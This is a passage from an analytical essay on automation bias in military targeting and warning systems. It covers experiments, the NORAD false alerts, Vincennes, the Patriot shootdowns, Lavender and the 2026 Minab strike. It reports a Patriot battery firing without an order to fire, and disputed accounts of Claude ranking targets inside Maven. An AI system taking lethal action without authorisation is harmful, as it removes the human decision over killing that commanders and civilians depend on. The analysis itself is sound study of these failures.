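Officers' reluctance to approve individual strikes may also do little to limit the total number. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. If officers approved strikes on 90% of the analysts' targets and only 45% of the system's, they would approve 90 of the analysts' targets a year and more than 8,000 of the system's. Shereshevsky's concern is the scale of lawful destruction, and he presents it as theory rather than as a finding of the experiments.

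### Australian trainees and labels on the screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to watch 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and decide whether to shoot. The trainees played gunners who controlled a remote weapon with a computer mouse and had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. An unknown person appeared with a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and with a gun or a phone in the other. The participants' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

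Some clips had labels like those of an object-recognition program, some of which were wrong, and other clips had no labels. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often participants decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trusted their own eyes, perhaps because the briefing had warned them that labels might be wrong.

Such a warning leaves people to guess how often the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues gave participants an actual reliability figure, which helped them adjust. If the trainees did ignore the labels completely, they might have acted differently had they known that the labels were right 95% of the time.

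Participants could not always judge correctly by eye. The published estimates for the sharper version of the first set imply that they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have improved those decisions substantially, but they had no detectable effect. In the sharper version of the second set, participants were right roughly 95% of the time whether the person held a gun or a phone, so correct labels could hardly have improved their decisions.

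But the experiment was too small to show that labels have no effect. If participants were right 70% of the time with wrong labels, the estimates for the sharper clips in the first set are compatible with their being right anywhere from about 57% to 84% of the time with correct labels. A 14-percentage-point difference in how often soldiers shoot the right people would matter a great deal. The result is evidence against an overwhelming automation bias, but not against a moderate one.

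### Why the studies found so little automation bias

| | West Point | Israel | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 cadets | 2,015 military personnel | 81 trainee officers |
| Decision | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Approve a strike or not | Shoot or not |
| Comparison | Cadets and public | AI and human intelligence | Right, wrong and no labels |
| Main result | Cadets followed less wrong advice | More strikes approved on human intelligence | No detectable effect of labels |

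The experiments made it fairly easy to resist a machine's advice. Cadets had to answer before they saw any advice, and the easier pictures contained enough information to answer correctly. The Australians could watch the person on video and judge what they were holding. In practice, an officer may see a detection first and have little time to examine the picture behind it.

People may defer more when they can't see clearly. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from a robot, and reported that they trusted the robot too much. This is consistent with the Australian result, because a person who has just watched somebody raise a rifle needs advice less than a person looking at an ambiguous picture. Satellite images of camouflaged vehicles are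 often ambiguous.

Participants also had no chance to get used to a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. The cadets were unfamiliar with the adviser, received at most ten recommendations from it and finished the survey in about 12 minutes. An analyst who has handled thousands of alarms may accept or dismiss them by habit, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show which.

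None of these experiments measured what people do when the machine gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not detect this half of automation bias, which they call errors of omission.

Real operations could produce more or less automation bias than these studies found, because the pressures missing from the experiments work in different directions. Like the busiest students in Manzey's experiments, a tired targeting officer might approve most alarms from a system that is usually right and dismiss most from one that is usually wrong. Repeated false alarms should make officers less willing to act, while a commander who demands more targets should make them more willing. Experiments without these pressures can't show which effect would be stronger.

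Participants also knew that researchers were studying them and that nobody would die, so they may have taken more or less care than usual. The Israeli personnel may have known of public criticism of AI targeting. Unnamed intelligence officers had described checks in Gaza that lasted only seconds, in accounts that Fortune (2024) could not verify. Somebody who has heard such accounts may want to appear careful in a survey but might behave differently with thousands of real approvals to get through.

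Command pressure is the hardest of these influences to reproduce in a survey, because it changes what counts as an individual's error. A Georgia Tech article (2026) argues that the success of such systems depends more on organisational factors than on the technology, and that loose rules of engagement probably explain more of the excessive civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias does. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about standard procedures that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. If a commander orders officers to approve every detection that scores above 0.6, and 30% of those detections are wrong, an officer who obeys will approve all the wrong ones, even with perfectly calibrated trust. Training that officer to be more sceptical would make no difference until the commander changed the order.

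## Military cases of trusted and dismissed machine warnings

Experiments leave out much of what makes a real decision hard, such as fear, fatigue and a commander's orders, which investigations of real incidents include. But investigators usually choose an incident because of how it ended, and they can't rerun it with a crew that trusted its machines a little more or a little less.

### American missile warnings, 1979 and 1980

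In 1980 the United States watched for a nuclear attack with infrared satellites, which detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars, which tracked the missiles. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent its results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and to command posts at the Pentagon and in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four sites.

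When a detection looked suspicious, officers at the four posts held a conference call. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, counted these calls from January 1979 to June 1980:

| Conference | Reason | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Harmless events, or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | A detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
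| Threat assessment | A possible threat that needed more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack | A persisting threat that needed the president | 0 |

Officers held about seven routine conferences a day. No attack came, so the positive predictive value (PPV) was zero for all three kinds of conference. Of the four threat assessments, one followed a Soviet training exercise with real missiles, one came after a radar detected a falling rocket body, and two began with false data from NORAD's own computers.

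On 9 November 1979, screens showed a mass attack that was only test data. Hart and Goldwater say the data entered the live system by accident, and so does a 1981 report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

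People may have believed this warning at first. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". If so, the conclusion didn't last, because the alert never went beyond a threat assessment conference. The satellites and radars had detected no launches.

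The next serious error came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200, and SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The US Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alert* (1980), from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, reports that SAC's display then showed 2,020 missiles, and the Pentagon's showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

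To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos, which made the test messages look like reports of an attack. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different posts saw different attacks. Brown adds that the sensor readings were on the same boards as the computer's output. Officers could therefore quickly check the alarm against independent data, which the experiments suggest is what people need most.

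They could also take a useful precaution while they were unsure. SAC had bomber crews start their engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. The crews could shut the engines down again, and sending them to attack would have taken many further steps. Under the threshold rule, a precaution that is reversible and does little harm if the alarm is false should have a much lower threshold than a nuclear launch.

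But one precaution can also trigger another. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pacific Command responded as usual by preparing its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than a land-based missile takes to arrive.

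Three days later the same fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A new program meant to catch the error did not recognise it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the test message and added a display of its outgoing messages. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the crews.

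Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data. But they noticed an "air of confusion" afterwards and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* quotes Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, as saying after the 1979 error that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that people handled them with a disturbing complacency.

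### The Soviet warning of 1983, and what survival hides

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. The incident is less well documented publicly than the American errors, and much of the public record comes from interviews Petrov gave years later.

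Petrov said five missiles made no sense as a first strike and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but they could detect missiles only several minutes into flight, so at first the lack of confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm. He also said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false.

The small size of the apparent attack was evidence of a false alarm. Suppose 1 in 100 real first strikes would begin with five or fewer missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing five missiles would then cut the odds of a real attack to a fiftieth of what they were before. But this reasoning fails when a false alarm looks realistic. The 1979 test data imitated a large attack, so an officer who judged only by size might well have believed it. An enemy who knew that officers dismiss small attacks could also start with one.

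These cases make doubt look wise partly because they are the ones we can read about. If officers had believed a false warning and launched, there might have been no inquiry. Even if each of the four American threat assessments had carried a 50% risk of nuclear war, there would have been about a 1 in 16 chance of avoiding war all four times, and the reports written afterwards could have been just as reassuring.

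No real attack came, so nobody knows whether these officers would have recognised one. Someone who dismissed every warning without checking would also have been right every time. The inquiries are more useful for showing how the officers checked the warnings than for showing that they were right.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output, which would make the shootdown a case of algorithm aversion.

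The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. Aegis did record correct data. The aircraft was climbing through about 12,000 feet at roughly 380 knots, and its transponder was sending a type of code that airliners use. But military aircraft can send such codes too, and Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner. The crew had marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" after it took off from an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military.

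The crew then misread the data. One operator reported a military code that suggested an F-14 fighter. His equipment was probably still set to the area around the airfield and picked up the code from another aircraft. Others reported that the approaching aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing. The large screens in the combat centre did not show altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout, so an operator had to compare readings over time to notice a climb.

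The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, having received no answer to radio warnings. The inquiry concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack may have played a major role. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that later investigations, including one by *Newsweek*, also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. A correct reading was possible, since the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

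The crew thought they were acting on what Aegis showed, so they did not knowingly overrule good advice. The captain took the mistaken reports for Aegis output, so telling him to trust Aegis more might even have made him more confident in them. Displaying the word "climbing" beside the aircraft on the large screen would have been more useful.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriots hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him.

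In the first case, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of its flight path. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder probably wasn't working, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the Patriot crew had limited information about nearby aircraft. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and covered little about recognising false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

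The crew would have had good reason to doubt the classification if they had known how to use base rates. The Iraqi air force did not fly during the invasion, so the base rate of anti-radiation missiles must have been extremely low. Patriot also had a history of false tracks and wrong classifications. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on the Army's review of the shootdowns, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that prewar tests had exposed such problems and the Army had not properly dealt with them.

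The F/A-18 case began with a false track of a ballistic missile, possibly caused by interference between Patriot radars. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When an order came to make them ready, the system fired without an order to fire.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million such chances, a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about two false targets.

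### Lavender: two accounts of the same program

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military was using a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a check of several hundred had found about 10% of them to be errors. Some described spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

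An error rate of 10% among marked people means a PPV of 90%, assuming the checkers could tell who had been wrongly marked. If the same rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is male can catch an error only when Lavender has marked a woman, so it would miss the wrongly marked men.

The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the original account of approvals within seconds is probably incorrect, citing a later 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

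No public record settles which account is right, and both could be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If officers approved targets without looking, they needed more time and a better check. If commanders knowingly accepted 90% certainty, an officer who approved such targets was following the rules. By the threshold rule, and leaving aside harm to others nearby, striking someone who is 90% likely to be a militant makes sense only if killing the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as letting a militant go. How much worse it is to kill the wrong person is a judgement about harm, which a better understanding of the software would not change.

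### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in Crootof (2026). She lists Minab beside mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Such errors are familiar enough that the strike alone is not evidence that AI caused the mistake.

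The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Military Times cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016, and reports that the school had its own website. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile. Airwars reports that, as of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

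The explanation for the school strike comes mostly from unnamed officials. Associated Press (2026) quotes one as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. According to Military Times, sources told CNN in March that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, likewise blamed the people who compile target lists and said AI would be unlikely to make this error.

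Albergotti's sources said the compound was probably on a list that the military had built up over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The software could catch a mistake only after a person suspected one, and reviewers with old information had little reason to.

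The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

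In September 2026, Bloomberg added AI to the list of causes, citing officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon review. A later Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, lists the causes as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. The New Indian Express, Zee News and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* repeat the September account in more detail, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

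According to these reports, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are accurate, staff were relying on a check that Maven did not perform, and the absence of a warning was no evidence that the intelligence was current or consistent.

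This also explains how the March and September accounts can both be right. People made and kept the false record, and other people then assumed software would have caught it. Palantir later added tools to Maven for re-examining the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many.

People had labelled the site of the Minab school as military years before the strike. None of these accounts describes an image-recognition program examining the school and giving it that label, so they don't show that the strike resulted from a classifier's false alarm. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, but that figure is for object recognition and doesn't explain this strike.

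Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which ran inside Maven. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts shows that it selected the school.

The case is better evidence about checking targets quickly. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days, and Maven cut some work from hours to minutes. The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, and that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each independently caught half of all errors, about 3% of errors would get past all of them. But if all five start from the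 same database entry and none looks for newer evidence, they may catch few more errors than one reviewer would.

The missing check was probably feasible. Comparing each of 1,000 targets with a recent picture, at half an hour each, would take 21 people three eight-hour days. An automatic comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts now propose, could take less time. If five of the 1,000 sites had become civilian, and the comparison flagged all five along with 5% of the rest, staff would have 55 alarms to examine, which would take about 27 hours. Only five of the alarms (9%) would be true, but any of those five sites could be a school.

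The Pentagon had meanwhile cut staff who might have done this work. Bloomberg's sources said Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from it reviewed the site. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's review had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the review was continuing. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Their publication could change the account of Maven's role.

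### Where better calibrated trust would have helped

If the people involved had known exactly how reliable each machine was for the task in front of them, the Tornado's crew would probably have lived. Knowing how often the software mistook aircraft for missiles would have given the Patriot crew a strong reason to wait, in a war without Iraqi aircraft. The F/A-18's pilot might still have died, because the system fired without a further decision. In that case, only the people who chose automatic mode or ordered the launchers ready could have used the knowledge.

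Better calibration would have changed little on the *Vincennes*, because the crew misread accurate data. In June 1980 the officers already had good reason to doubt the warning, and the remedy was a better message format and a working chip. Whether better calibration would have helped with Lavender depends on which account is true.

In the Minab case, staff who knew that Maven was not checking for stale records would have had no reason to treat the absence of a warning as a review. They would still have needed a recent image and time to examine it. They also trusted the database too much. A command can calibrate that trust before a war by comparing a random sample of entries with current imagery. If four of 100 entries were out of date, it would expect about 40 stale entries among 1,000 targets, and staff could not be highly confident in any single target without checking a current image of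 it.
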